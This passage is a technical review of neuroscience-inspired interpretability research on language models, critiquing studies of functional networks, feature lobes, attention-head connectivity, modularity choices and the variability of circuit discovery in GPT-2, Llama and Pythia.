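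Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks*, used the same idea to make models smaller, by keeping the units in the networks and removing others. They acknowledge that which units belong to a network can vary with the texts used to find it, so they ran ICA on many batches of 40 texts and kept every unit that appeared in any batch's networks. They also tried between 10 and 512 components. The pruned model predicted text best with 256, but the results did not improve steadily, and they suspected that ICA had failed to converge at 512. Combining unstable maps is sensible for pruning, since the goal is only to avoid deleting useful units, but the same instability is evidence against the borders in a parcellation.

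### Matching groups of units to brain networks

In *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried to link groups of units directly to brain networks. They gave BERT and three generations of Llama a story that 59 people had heard in a scanner. They summarized the activity of each model's units as 64 patterns over time, assigned each unit to its main pattern, and used the patterns to predict activity throughout the brain. They then labelled each pattern's brain map by its overlap with Yeo's 17 networks.

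For each pattern and voxel, Sun and colleagues tested whether the average weight across the 59 listeners differed from zero, and corrected for the number of voxels. This rules out a link that appears in only a few listeners by chance. But everyone heard the same story, so any signal that follows the story's timing, such as the number of words per second, would also pass the test. The position and word-rate results of Hadidi and colleagues show how much such signals can explain. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained model or with simple features of the story, and they acknowledge that they used only one scanning session.

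They also conclude that more advanced models have a more consistent organization. As one piece of evidence, they took the patterns in each model that activated visual areas and deactivated the language network, and correlated them with one another over time. The correlations varied least in Llama 3, with a standard deviation of 0.02 compared with 0.16 to 0.21 in the other models. But Llama 3 had only three such patterns, which give three correlations, and three values can easily be close together by chance. Llama 2 had six patterns and 15 correlations. The number of patterns was also fixed at 64 for every model, although BERT has 9,216 of these units and the Llama models have 131,072, so the summaries may not be comparable.

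### Functional networks as fingerprints

In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used functional networks to detect whether one model is a modified copy of another. They ran ten Wikipedia texts through both models and used ICA to extract 64 networks from each. They correlated the activity of every network in one model with that of every network in the other, averaged the correlations over the texts, and reported the highest of the 4,096 averages.

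The null here is a set of independently trained models, which suits the question well. The researchers searched 4,096 pairs of networks in the unrelated models too, so the comparison accounts for the search. LLaMA2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95, and a version with 700 billion tokens of further training scored 0.83 against the chat version. Seven pairs of models that the paper presents as unrelated scored between 0.17 and 0.38.

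Seven comparison pairs are too few to support a strong accusation of copying, because even a score above all seven has a p-value of (1 + 0)/(7 + 1) = 0.125. Two Qwen models with about 7 billion and 3 billion parameters scored 0.54, above the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues describe as strong. Developers usually train different sizes of a model separately, so the score may reflect similar training data instead of copied weights. The most useful pairs to add would therefore be unrelated models with similar training data.

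The fingerprint could also work perfectly even if the functional regions were not real. A modified copy inherits most of the original's weights, so almost any fixed way of summarizing the activations might give similar results for both. To find out whether the functional networks matter, the researchers could replace them with principal components and see if the test still separates copies from unrelated models.

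### Lobes of sparse autoencoder features

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for regions among about 16,000 features from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. Each feature has a direction in the model's activation space. The researchers recorded which features were active within the same blocks of 256 tokens across 50,000 documents, and clustered the features by how often they occurred together into groups they called "lobes". With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers.

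They then asked whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. First, they clustered the features again, this time by direction, and measured how well the two clusterings agreed. The agreement was 954 standard deviations above the result for shuffled labels. Second, they trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction. The classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

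These tests show that co-occurrence and direction are related, but neither tests whether the features form groups. Suppose the features ranged smoothly from mathematics to conversation, and features close together on this range tended to occur together and to point in similar directions. Splitting the features in two by co-occurrence would then produce nearly the same groups as splitting them by direction, and shuffling the labels would destroy the agreement, even though the features formed no distinct groups. The number of standard deviations also depends on the number of features. If two balanced clusterings of 16,000 features agreed on 55% of them, compared with 50% by chance, the result would be more than 12 standard deviations above chance.

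Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls a null model a "strawman" if it omits known structure that would produce the claimed effect. He estimates that analyses with such null models have affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks in a decade. A null model of random directions is a strawman by this definition. Li and colleagues report that the features spread much further in some directions than in others, and that features with similar directions tend to occur together. A better null model would preserve both properties but have no gaps between groups.

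The lobes also depended on the choice of method. Li and colleagues tried five measures of co-occurrence and reported the statistical tests for the one that best matched the features' directions. Every measure found a lobe for code and mathematics, which makes that distinction more convincing than the others. Even so, the features could plausibly vary along a smooth range instead of forming separate lobes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes groups of features that vary together continuously and form a geometric shape, such as a curve or surface. Any borders within such a shape would be arbitrary.

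### Testing whether regions are real

A comparison with data that contain no groups is the most direct test. Following Dinga and colleagues, the researcher would:

1. Choose a measure of how well separated the groups are, such as the share of variation between them.
2. Generate many data sets of the same size from one continuous distribution that matches the spread and correlations of the real data.
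3. Repeat the entire analysis on each one, including the choice of k and any choice between methods.
4. Count how often the simulated groups are at least as well separated as the real ones.

Activations often include a few extreme values, so they can appear more clustered than data simulated from a normal distribution even when they contain no groups. Repeating the test with simulated data that also has extreme values would be safer.

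The map's stability is a separate requirement. Restarting the algorithm from a different random point tests only the algorithm, while using new texts tests whether the map depends on the sample. Analysing another training run of the same model tests whether the map holds beyond one set of weights, but the researcher would have to match regions between runs by their activity on the same texts.

Agreement between maps also needs a baseline. Suppose the data form a round cloud in two dimensions and k-means cuts it in half at a random angle each time. Two cuts will agree on 75% of the points on average, after the researcher matches the labels. If the cloud is long and narrow, agreement will be nearly perfect because the algorithm will cut it across the middle every time. An unstable map is therefore good evidence against fixed regions, but a stable map can still result from dividing a continuous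 range.

Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023), in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, show how to check a map on new texts, although they found their networks by contrasting topics instead of clustering. They built a network for each of five academic subjects from four runs, then used these networks to identify the subject of each set of prompts in a fifth run. All five identifications were correct, and the same procedure produced no network for random prompts. The networks are therefore repeatable, though they may only reflect each subject's vocabulary.

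The third test is whether the regions predict the effects of ablation on tasks that played no part in drawing the map. A researcher might predict that removing a "mathematics" region will harm algebra and unit conversion but not translation, then test those tasks for the first time. To separate a region from a continuous range, the researcher can ablate small groups of units from different places on the map and fit

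damage = a + b × position + c × region,

where position is the group's place on the range from conversation to mathematics, and region is 1 on the mathematical side of the border and 0 on the other. If the units form a continuous range, position should account for the damage and c should be close to zero. If the border is real, damage to mathematics should jump when the ablated units cross it, even between groups whose positions are almost the same.

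## Functional connectivity between attention heads

After dividing a brain into regions, neuroscientists often study the connections between them. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring, which researchers estimate with scans that trace bundles of nerve fibres. Functional connectivity is the correlation between two regions' activity over time. Interest in it grew after Biswal and colleagues found in 1995 that activity in the left and right motor cortices fluctuates together even when a person is resting. Researchers can calculate the correlation for every pair of regions and treat the brain as a network, with regions as nodes and correlations as links.

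Rubinov lists "functional connectivity" among terms that suggest more than they mean. The term means only that activity in two regions is correlated, but it suggests a connection that causes some function.

### Shared input and head movement

Two regions can be strongly correlated without exchanging any signals. Suppose both receive the same input, with variance σ², and each adds independent activity of its own, with variance τ². Their correlation is

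σ² / (σ² + τ²).

If the shared input has twice the variance of each region's own activity, the correlation is 0.67, although neither region affects the other.

When people move their heads in the scanner, this also creates false patterns. *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks* (2012) showed that movement weakens many correlations between distant regions and strengthens many between nearby ones, even after the usual corrections. Children tend to move more than adults, so movement alone can make long-distance connections seem to strengthen with age. The research team revised its earlier conclusions about brain development because of this finding. Neuroscientists already knew that movement distorts task-based scans, but *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact* (2016) notes that nobody explored its effect on functional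 connectivity for 16 years, until three reports appeared in early 2012.

Researchers now often discard images taken during movement. They can also check for remaining effects of movement by testing whether each connection looks stronger or weaker in people who moved more, as *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates* does.

### The dispute over the global signal

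Breathing and heart rate affect the fMRI signal throughout the brain. To remove such effects, many researchers calculate the global signal g(t), the average over all voxels, and fit

S_i(t) = β_i g(t) + x_i(t)

for each voxel i. They then correlate the remainders, x_i, instead of the original signals, S_i. A landmark 2005 study that used this procedure reported two large brain networks whose activity moves in opposite directions.

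In 2009, Murphy, Birn and colleagues, in *The Impact of Global Signal Regression on Resting State Correlations*, showed that the procedure forces negative values to appear. The β values always average exactly 1, so the remainders add up to zero at every moment. For any chosen voxel, numbered 1 here, it follows that

sum of cov(x₁, x_j) over all other voxels = −var(x₁).

The total is negative whatever the brain is doing. With only two voxels, x₂ = −x₁, so their correlation is always −1. Murphy and colleagues stated the result for correlations, but it is exact for covariances, and for correlations only if all the remainders have the same variance.

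In one of 12 resting volunteers, the share of voxels with a strong negative correlation to the chosen region rose from about 0.2% to 12% after the procedure. In another experiment, eight people watched a flashing checkerboard while holding their breath at different times. Breath-holding raises the signal across the whole brain. After the procedure, the location of the negative correlations depended on the timing of the breath-holding. If the procedure had only removed the effect of breath-holding, the maps should have matched those from scans in which the same people only watched the checkerboard.

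In a competing 2009 paper, Fox and colleagues accepted the mathematics but defended global signal regression because it brought correlations closer to the brain's known anatomy. The two lead authors, Murphy and Fox, later agreed in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017) that the mathematics requires negative values in each person but does not require them to appear in the same places in different people. Without a known right answer, it is hard to test whether any particular negative correlation in a real brain is an artifact.

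Recent evidence on global signal regression is still mixed. Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals*, recorded electrical brain activity during scanning and analysed data from 11 people. They found that the regression reduced false connections due to heart rate and breathing but preserved connections related to electrical activity. *A new fMRI quality metric using multi-echo information* found that recordings of heartbeat and breathing explained only about 20% of the global signal's variance on average. It concluded that the regression also removes neural activity, and found that connectivity predicted people's characteristics less well afterwards.

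Discarding the negative correlations after global signal regression doesn't solve the problem. *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* (Gotts, Saad and colleagues, 2013) compared people with and without autism. The regression changed which pairs of brain regions had the strongest correlations and reversed the direction of differences between the groups.

### Known structure presented as a discovery

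Even after removing false correlations, researchers can make an error that Rubinov calls circular analysis of knowledge, in which they present something they already know as a new finding. In double dipping, researchers mistake noise for a finding, but a result of circular analysis of knowledge may be perfectly repeatable.

Neuroscientists know that brain networks contain clusters and that some regions have many more connections than others. These two facts are enough to produce several features that seem more important, including a densely connected "core". A study that compares the brain with random networks that lack clusters will almost always find the core significant, but this result only reflects the clusters already known to exist. Rubinov found at least one such analysis in 56% of the network neuroscience studies he evaluated, and used this to estimate that over 3,000 studies are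 affected. He calls the estimate rough and did not assess how many of the studies' main conclusions were affected.

His remedy is a benchmark model, which generates random networks with all the important known features but no others. He demonstrates it on a small artificial network with a "controllable core", a group of regions that needs little stimulation to activate:

| Comparison | Typical core score in random networks | Score in the network studied | p-value |
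|---|---|---|---|
| Connections per region only | 2.72 | 3.02 | below 0.01 |
| Connections per region and clusters | 3.00 | 3.02 | 0.36 |

The core seems to be a discovery only when the comparison leaves out the clusters. Building a benchmark model requires agreement on what the field already knows, and Rubinov acknowledges that many parts of neuroscience lack such agreement. Building one for a transformer is easier because its architecture is completely known.

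### Treating attention heads as brain regions

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) applied these methods to language models, with attention heads as the nodes, to describe how all the heads in a model are organized before choosing a task to study. They stress that they are borrowing the statistics without claiming that transformers work like brains.

A head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine where it attends, while the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what it writes to the residual stream. Multiplying them in pairs gives W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_OV = W_V W_O. The structural connectivity from head A to a head B in a later layer is

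‖W_OV^A W_QK^B‖ + ‖W_OV^A (W_QK^B)ᵀ‖ + ‖W_OV^A W_OV^B‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The three terms measure how strongly A's output could affect B's queries, keys and values. This is a capacity for influence, and the model may not use it on any given text.

To measure functional connectivity, Li and colleagues ran ordinary text through each model and recorded the size of each head's output at every token, x_i(t) = ‖o_i(t)‖. They then correlated these sizes between heads. Their main version also removes the effect of the residual stream's size, r(t), through a partial correlation:

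ρ_AB·r = (ρ_AB − ρ_Ar ρ_Br) / √((1 − ρ_Ar²)(1 − ρ_Br²)).

If two heads have a correlation of 0.50 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.70 with the stream's size, their partial correlation after controlling for that size is only 0.02. Another pair, with corresponding correlations of 0.40 and 0.20, has a partial correlation of 0.38, so the adjustment changes which pair ranks higher.

Li and colleagues compare this step to removing the global signal from a brain scan, but r(t) is not the average of the heads' signals, so the algebra that forces negative correlations in the scan data does not apply. The greater concern is that the step removes too little. Heads in different layers read different versions of the residual stream, but the formula uses a single size per token for all of them. Two heads can also respond to the same content in the stream without that content affecting the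 stream's overall size.

Li and colleagues found strong connectivity between heads in the same layer. These heads run in parallel, so none of them can influence another while the model processes a fixed text. Any correlation between them must come from their inputs.

A few unusual tokens could create correlations between attention heads, much as a person's head movement can create correlations between brain regions in a scan. Li and colleagues split the text for their GPT-2 analysis into windows of 1,024 tokens, and at the first token of each window, every head can attend only to that token. If two otherwise unrelated heads both had outputs 30 standard deviations above normal at one token in 1,000, their correlation would be about 0.47. Repeating the analysis without the first token of each window would be an easy check, but Li and colleagues don't report doing this.

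### Communities and null models

To group the heads, Li and colleagues set negative correlations to zero and looked for communities, which are groups of heads with stronger connections to one another than chance would predict. The standard score for such a division is modularity:

Q(γ) = (1/2m) × sum over i and j of (W_ij − γ k_i k_j / 2m) δ(c_i, c_j).

Here W_ij is the connection between heads i and j, k_i is the total strength of head i's connections, and 2m is the sum of k_i over all heads. The term δ(c_i, c_j) is 1 if the two heads are in the same community and 0 otherwise. Higher values of the resolution, γ, favour smaller communities.

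Checking every possible division of the heads into communities would take far too long, so the study used the Louvain algorithm. It starts with each head in its own community and moves heads one at a time to other communities whenever this raises the modularity, Q. It then merges each community into a single node and repeats the process until Q stops rising.

They describe four null models:

| Null model | What it preserves | What it removes |
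|---|---|---|
| Scramble the timing of each head's activity | How quickly each head's activity varies | All relationships between heads, including shared input |
| Rewire the functional network | The number of connections per head | The layers |
| Shuffle heads within each layer | The layers | The position of individual heads |
| Shuffle the labels of known circuit heads | The communities and the number of heads with each label | The link between labels and layers |

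By Rubinov's standard, the first two nulls are too weak to support claims about learned organization, because shared input or the layers alone could produce a significant result. Shuffling within layers is much closer to a benchmark model. The paper reports results for the fourth null and for similar shuffles of query groups, but not for the first three.

### Grouped heads in Llama

The first validation used Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads. Each group of four heads in a layer shares its key and value matrices, a design called grouped-query attention. Li and colleagues predicted that heads in the same group would have similar incoming connections, show stronger functional connectivity and tend to fall in the same community. They fixed these hypotheses before collecting any Llama data and corrected for all five tests, which is better practice than in many of the neuroimaging studies described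 earlier.

| Measure | Same group | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of incoming connections to keys | 0.997 | 0.958 between groups |
| Similarity of incoming connections to values | 0.995 | 0.942 between groups |
| Similarity of incoming connections to queries | 0.981 | 0.958 between groups |
| Strength of functional connectivity | 0.360 | 0.176 between groups |
| Share of a group in its most common community | 79.5% | 68.5% after shuffling within layers |

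Every test reached the lowest p-value that 10,000 shuffles allow, about 0.0001, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the results for keys and values hold by construction, since the heads share those matrices. They consider the query result more informative, but its formula also contains the shared key matrix, so the architecture may explain part of that result.

The functional results provide better evidence, because heads with the same keys and values could still attend to different tokens. But the community result is small, with an average of 3.2 of the four heads in a group in the same community, compared with 2.7 after shuffling. The difference is 16 standard deviations mainly because the model has 256 groups. A copy of Llama with random weights would show how much of the difference comes from the architecture, but the study used a random-weight control only for GPT-2.

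### Partial recovery of a known circuit

The second validation used a circuit in GPT-2 Small that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild*. This circuit performs the task that Dahiya and Blondin also studied, in which the model should supply "Mary" and not the repeated name, "John". Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as part of the circuit and sorted them into seven classes by role. Li and colleagues looked for communities of heads while the model processed unrelated text, then checked whether heads of the same class were in the same community.

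They used two scores. Purity is the share of the 26 heads that are in the most common community for their class. Normalized mutual information is

2I(C;Y) / (H(C) + H(Y)),

where I(C;Y) measures how much a head's community reveals about its class, and H(C) and H(Y) measure how varied the communities and classes are. It ranges from 0 to 1 and, unlike purity, rewards communities that separate the classes.

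| | Mutual information | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Trained model, shuffled labels | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| Random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |

All four results for the trained model were significant after correction, and the random-weight control rules out the architecture alone as the explanation. But the gap between 0.05 and 0.41 exaggerates the success. Shuffled labels already score 0.17, because some agreement is inevitable with few heads and many classes.

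A high purity score is especially easy to get, since putting every head in one community would give a perfect purity of 1 but no information. Compared with shuffled labels, the real communities placed only four or five more heads with the rest of their class.

The shuffle also ignores a simple known fact, that the classes are at different depths. Numbering the layers from 0 to 11, the heads that detect repeated or previous tokens are in layers 0 to 4, the induction heads (which also detect repetition) in layers 5 and 6, and the heads that suppress the repeated name in layers 7 and 8. The three classes of heads that affect the output name directly are all in layers 9 to 11. Cutting the model into equal blocks of layers, with no activity data at all, gives these scores for the same 26 heads:

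| Division | Mutual information | Expected with shuffled labels | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities found by Li and colleagues | 0.37 to 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| Two blocks of six layers | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| Three blocks of four layers | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Four blocks of three layers | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Layer number alone therefore matches the circuit better than functional connectivity does. The communities might still contain some information beyond depth, which a researcher could test by shuffling labels only between heads in the same or neighbouring layers. They could also check whether the communities separate the three classes in layers 9 to 11, where depth does little to distinguish them.

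Even a result that passed these tests would only recover known structure. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the discovery of unknown circuits to future work. Recovering a known circuit is a sensible first check, but it doesn't show how often an unfamiliar community would be meaningful.

### The choice of resolution

Li and colleagues tried 16 values of γ from 0.5 to 2.0 and kept the division with the highest Q(γ). They chose this rule because it doesn't use the circuit labels, which avoids double dipping. However, the rule has a mathematical flaw. Weir, Emmons and colleagues (2017), in *Post-Processing Partitions to Identify Domains of Modularity Optimization*, show that the score of any fixed division is a straight line,

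Q(γ) = A − γP,

where A is the share of connection strength inside the communities and P is the share that chance would predict. P is always positive, so every line falls as γ rises. Consider three ways of dividing a network:

| Division | A | P | Q at γ = 0.5 | Q at γ = 1 | Q at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One community | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Two equal communities | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
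| Four equal communities | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The best division changes with γ, but the highest score is in the column for γ = 0.5. The same is true for any network, because the division that scores best at a higher γ would score even higher at 0.5. The rule therefore always selects the lowest value tried, unless the Louvain algorithm misses the best division.

The published numbers suggest the software did something else. A single community scores 0.5 at γ = 0.5, but Li and colleagues report a modularity of 0.176 for the trained GPT-2 and 0.008 for the random one. *Community detection for NetworkX*, the manual for the python-louvain software they used, defines the resolution setting as a "time" from a different paper, where higher values produce larger communities. Li and colleagues may also have scored every division with ordinary modularity, which fixes γ at 1. The rule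 would then favour divisions found at γ = 1. That is a reasonable default, but there would have been little point in trying the other 15 values.

Weir and colleagues describe better ways to choose γ. A researcher can compare the network's modularity at each γ with that of randomized networks and pick the value where the real network's modularity exceeds theirs the most. Their own method finds the range of γ over which each division has higher modularity than the others, and favours divisions with wide ranges. For the circuit result, the simplest safeguard would be to report both scores at all 16 values.

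### Comparing GPT-2 with Pythia

The third validation compared GPT-2 Small with Pythia-160M, which also has 12 layers of 12 heads. Li and colleagues correlated structural with functional connectivity across all pairs of heads in different layers. Over the whole network, the correlation was close to zero in both models. It was 0.20 in the middle and late thirds of GPT-2, while in Pythia it was 0.40 in the early third and −0.07 in the late third. They conclude that the method detects both a model's architecture and what the model learned.

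The models differ, but the comparison can't isolate training as the cause because they also encode position differently. Pythia rotates its queries and keys according to their position in the text, and the structural formula leaves out this rotation. There is also only one trained copy of each model, so it is unclear how much the correlations would vary between training runs. The Pythia runs that Trott compared, which differ only in their random seed, could provide a baseline for this variation.

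The largest structural connection was about 100,000 times stronger in the trained version of GPT-2 than in the random version. Larger weights could explain this difference more simply than learned organization. Each term in the formula multiplies four weight matrices, so weights 18 times larger would be enough to produce the difference.

### What intervention adds

Li and colleagues present functional connectivity as a source of hypotheses for causal experiments, and they acknowledge that it cannot separate direct influence from shared input. Neuroscientists face the same limitation but have fewer ways around it. They can study lesions or stimulate a region, but they can't change the signal one region sends to another while leaving the first region's other signals intact.

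Wang and colleagues used path patching to study the effects of individual attention heads. They ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output, only along a chosen path, with its output for a sentence containing three unrelated names. Replacing the direct contribution of any of three "name mover" heads greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct name, while doing the same to either of two "negative name mover" heads increased it. The functional connectivity measure can't distinguish these opposite effects by direction, because an output and its exact opposite have the same size.

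They also found "backup name movers", which normally do little to move the correct name to the output but take over when the regular name movers are ablated. Correlations in the intact model can't reveal what a head would do after such a change. (The choice of causal method also affects which heads a circuit appears to contain.)

Li and colleagues suggest that future work adapt dynamic causal modelling, which neuroscientists use to infer the direction of influence from brain recordings. Language model researchers need such inference less because they can measure influence directly by patching. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, few enough to patch every one. A researcher could then test whether functional connectivity predicts the measured effects better than the two heads' layers alone. If it does, functional connectivity could save computing time in Llama-3.1-8B,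 which has 507,904 such pairs, by identifying which to patch first.

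## Circuit discovery when analysts make different defensible choices

Patching measures causal effects directly, but researchers still have to choose the prompts, what replaces a component's output, and how large an effect must be to count. Two careful researchers can choose differently and find different circuits. Neuroscientists have measured how much such choices matter by giving many teams the same data set to analyze.

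### Seventy analyses of one data set

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 research teams the same fMRI recordings of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles with an equal chance of winning one sum or losing another. Nearly all the teams had previous fMRI publications. Each had up to 100 days to test the same nine hypotheses with its usual methods and answer yes or no to each. The hypotheses linked activity in particular brain regions to features of the gambles. No two teams used the same sequence of steps. Schonberg (2020), in *Reporting Summary*, adds that another 12 teams received the data but missed the deadline.

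The teams mostly agreed about four hypotheses: 84% supported one, and 6% supported each of three others. For each of the remaining five, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant result. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%.

The teams' statistical maps were more alike than their yes-or-no answers. The average correlation between two teams' unthresholded maps ranged from 0.18 to 0.52 across hypotheses, and from 0.44 to 0.85 within the largest group of similar maps for each hypothesis. In Botvinik-Nezer's 2020 supplement to the study, 32 teams' maps correlated above 0.7 with the average pattern, and three teams' maps correlated below 0.2. But even in the largest group for the first hypothesis, 38% of teams answered yes and 62% answered no.

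A threshold can turn a small difference into opposite answers. With a cutoff of z = 3.1, a team that finds 3.2 answers yes and a team that finds 3.0 answers no. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critique of how researchers interpret fMRI maps, points out that asking for a yes or no contributed to the divergence. But thresholds don't fully explain it, because the answers varied about as much as before when Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one set of region boundaries to every team's map.

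Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams' maps were negatively correlated with those of the main group. Four of these teams had used a model that did not separate the response to larger gains from the general response to the task.

A meta-analysis of the teams' maps was more informative than a count of their answers. It supported four hypotheses, only one of which most teams had supported, so many of the negative answers were probably missed effects.

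Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also ran two prediction markets, in which researchers bet on the share of teams that would report a significant result for each hypothesis. The average forecast was 60% among members of the analysis teams and 69% among other researchers, but the true average was 28%. Team members ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly by this share, but still overestimated its average by more than a factor of two.

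Analysts may disagree less on other data sets. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar project using fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen with light. At least 80% of the 38 analysis groups agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about the average response across participants.

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommended multiverse analysis, in which a researcher runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports how much the results vary. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* notes that this approach assumes every version is correct. If a researcher included the four teams' faulty model, its errors would look like legitimate disagreement.

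### Thousands of analyses of one circuit

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) carried out a multiverse analysis of circuit discovery in GPT-2 Small, using the task in which the model should supply "Mary" and not the repeated name, "John". Mahale was interested in regulation such as the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second analyst with the same tools would have produced a conflicting one.

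Mahale varied seven choices and took every option from a published implementation. One of the seven discovery objectives, the formulas that score each connection, crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations of options, or specifications. No circuit met the required standard in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 produced a result.

A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement. It recorded whether the circuit lay mainly in early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, which gives nine possible statements. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, lead to different statements:

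F = 1 − [sum of n_c(n_c − 1) over all statements] / [N(N − 1)],

where N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that led to statement c. Suppose ten analysts examine a model, and six reach one statement, three a second and one a third. Then

F = 1 − (6×5 + 3×2 + 1×0) / (10×9) = 1 − 36/90 = 0.60,

so 60% of the pairs disagree.

Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%, and the most common statement accounted for only 41.1% of specifications. With nine statements, the highest possible rate is about 89%. Mahale then calculated the rate using only pairs of specifications that made the same choice in one respect:

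| Choice held the same | Options in the plan | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.2% |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 3 | 70.7% |
| How the researcher alters the prompts for comparison | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

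Agreeing on a metric helps the most, but most pairs still disagree.

The same formula gives an average of about 30% for the 70 teams' yes-or-no answers. Mahale's simplest version of the rule, which also allows only two statements, had a flip rate of 39.5%. The comparison is rough because the 70 teams chose the methods they would normally use, while Mahale gave every combination equal weight, including many that no analyst may ever have used. The flip rate therefore isn't the probability that two real analysts would disagree.

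### How much of the disagreement is about size

The two most common statements were "early layers, distributed" (41%) and "late layers, sparse" (28%). Mahale considers them contradictory, but they often describe circuits of very different sizes. Of the 7,561 specifications, 2,492 selected a circuit with ten connections and 2,067 selected one with 10,000, almost a third of the connections in the model. A ten-connection circuit in the late layers could be part of a 10,000-connection circuit that lies mostly in the early layers.

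Circuit size also affects the structural finding that the median pair of circuits shares only 4% of its connections. This percentage is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them, so a ten-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-connection one overlaps with it by only 0.1%. About 18% of all pairs combine these two sizes.

Dropping size from the statements lowered the flip rate to 57.3%. When Mahale also compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the rate fell to 27.1% (95% interval 25.5% to 28.6%), still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance. This average covers very different cases, because circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections never disagreed with others of the same size.

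Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random ones of matching sizes. These flip rates include the size description:

| Circuits compared | Discovered | Random |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes together | 73% | 68% |
| Same size only, all sizes | 27% | 42% |
| 10 connections | 45% | 73% |
| 100 connections | 58% | 66% |
| 500 connections | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 connections | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 connections | 0% | 0% |

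When circuits of all sizes are compared together, the random circuits seem more consistent than the discovered ones. This is because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections includes every attention head and every feed-forward block (called an MLP block in these studies), so it always leads to the same statement. Among circuits of the same size, the discovered ones are more consistent on average, which indicates that the discovery methods do find something. But between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits are still more consistent, even though they explain nothing. Agreement between analysts is therefore not enough to show that a circuit is right.

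### What the discarded and inaccurate circuits mean

Mahale discarded 52% of the specifications, including 78% of those that used the sufficiency metric but almost none of those that used comprehensiveness. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the final set instead of the planned 25%. A different rule for accepting circuits might have produced a very different flip rate. The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

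Many of the remaining circuits also perform the task badly. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 95% as the circuits grew. Guessing between the two names would score 50%, so the smallest circuits barely explain the behaviour, and two of them can differ because neither explains it well.

Mahale argues that the circuits are not just different routes to the same answers, since they succeed on different prompts. The evidence is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what two circuits' accuracies would produce by chance. It was only 0.015, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance. But for small circuits that are close to guessing, a low kappa is unsurprising. For accurate circuits, it reveals little about their correct answers. Two circuits that are each right on 95% of prompts, with unrelated errors, give matching results on

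0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

of prompts, and their kappa is zero. They could use the same mechanism on most prompts and fail on different ones.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested more directly whether different circuits perform different computations. In their task, a model reads a random sequence of words, such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They kept the task the same but drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total. They used ACDC, a method that goes through a model's connections and removes those that barely affect the output.

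In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, barely less than the 0.39 overlap between circuits for the same band extracted from new samples of words. The low overlap between bands made the circuits for rare and common words look specialized, but most of that difference also appeared when the researchers repeated the extraction for the same band.

They then tested what the differences do:

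1. They identified the connections present in all five conditions, and those specific to a single band.
2. They added one band's specific connections to the shared ones and measured the gain in accuracy on that band.
3. They measured the gain on the other conditions.

If the connections were specialized, the gain would be much smaller on the other conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 76 percentage points on the original band and 73 on the other conditions. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. Swapping internal activity between prompts from different bands also worked as well as swapping it within a band.

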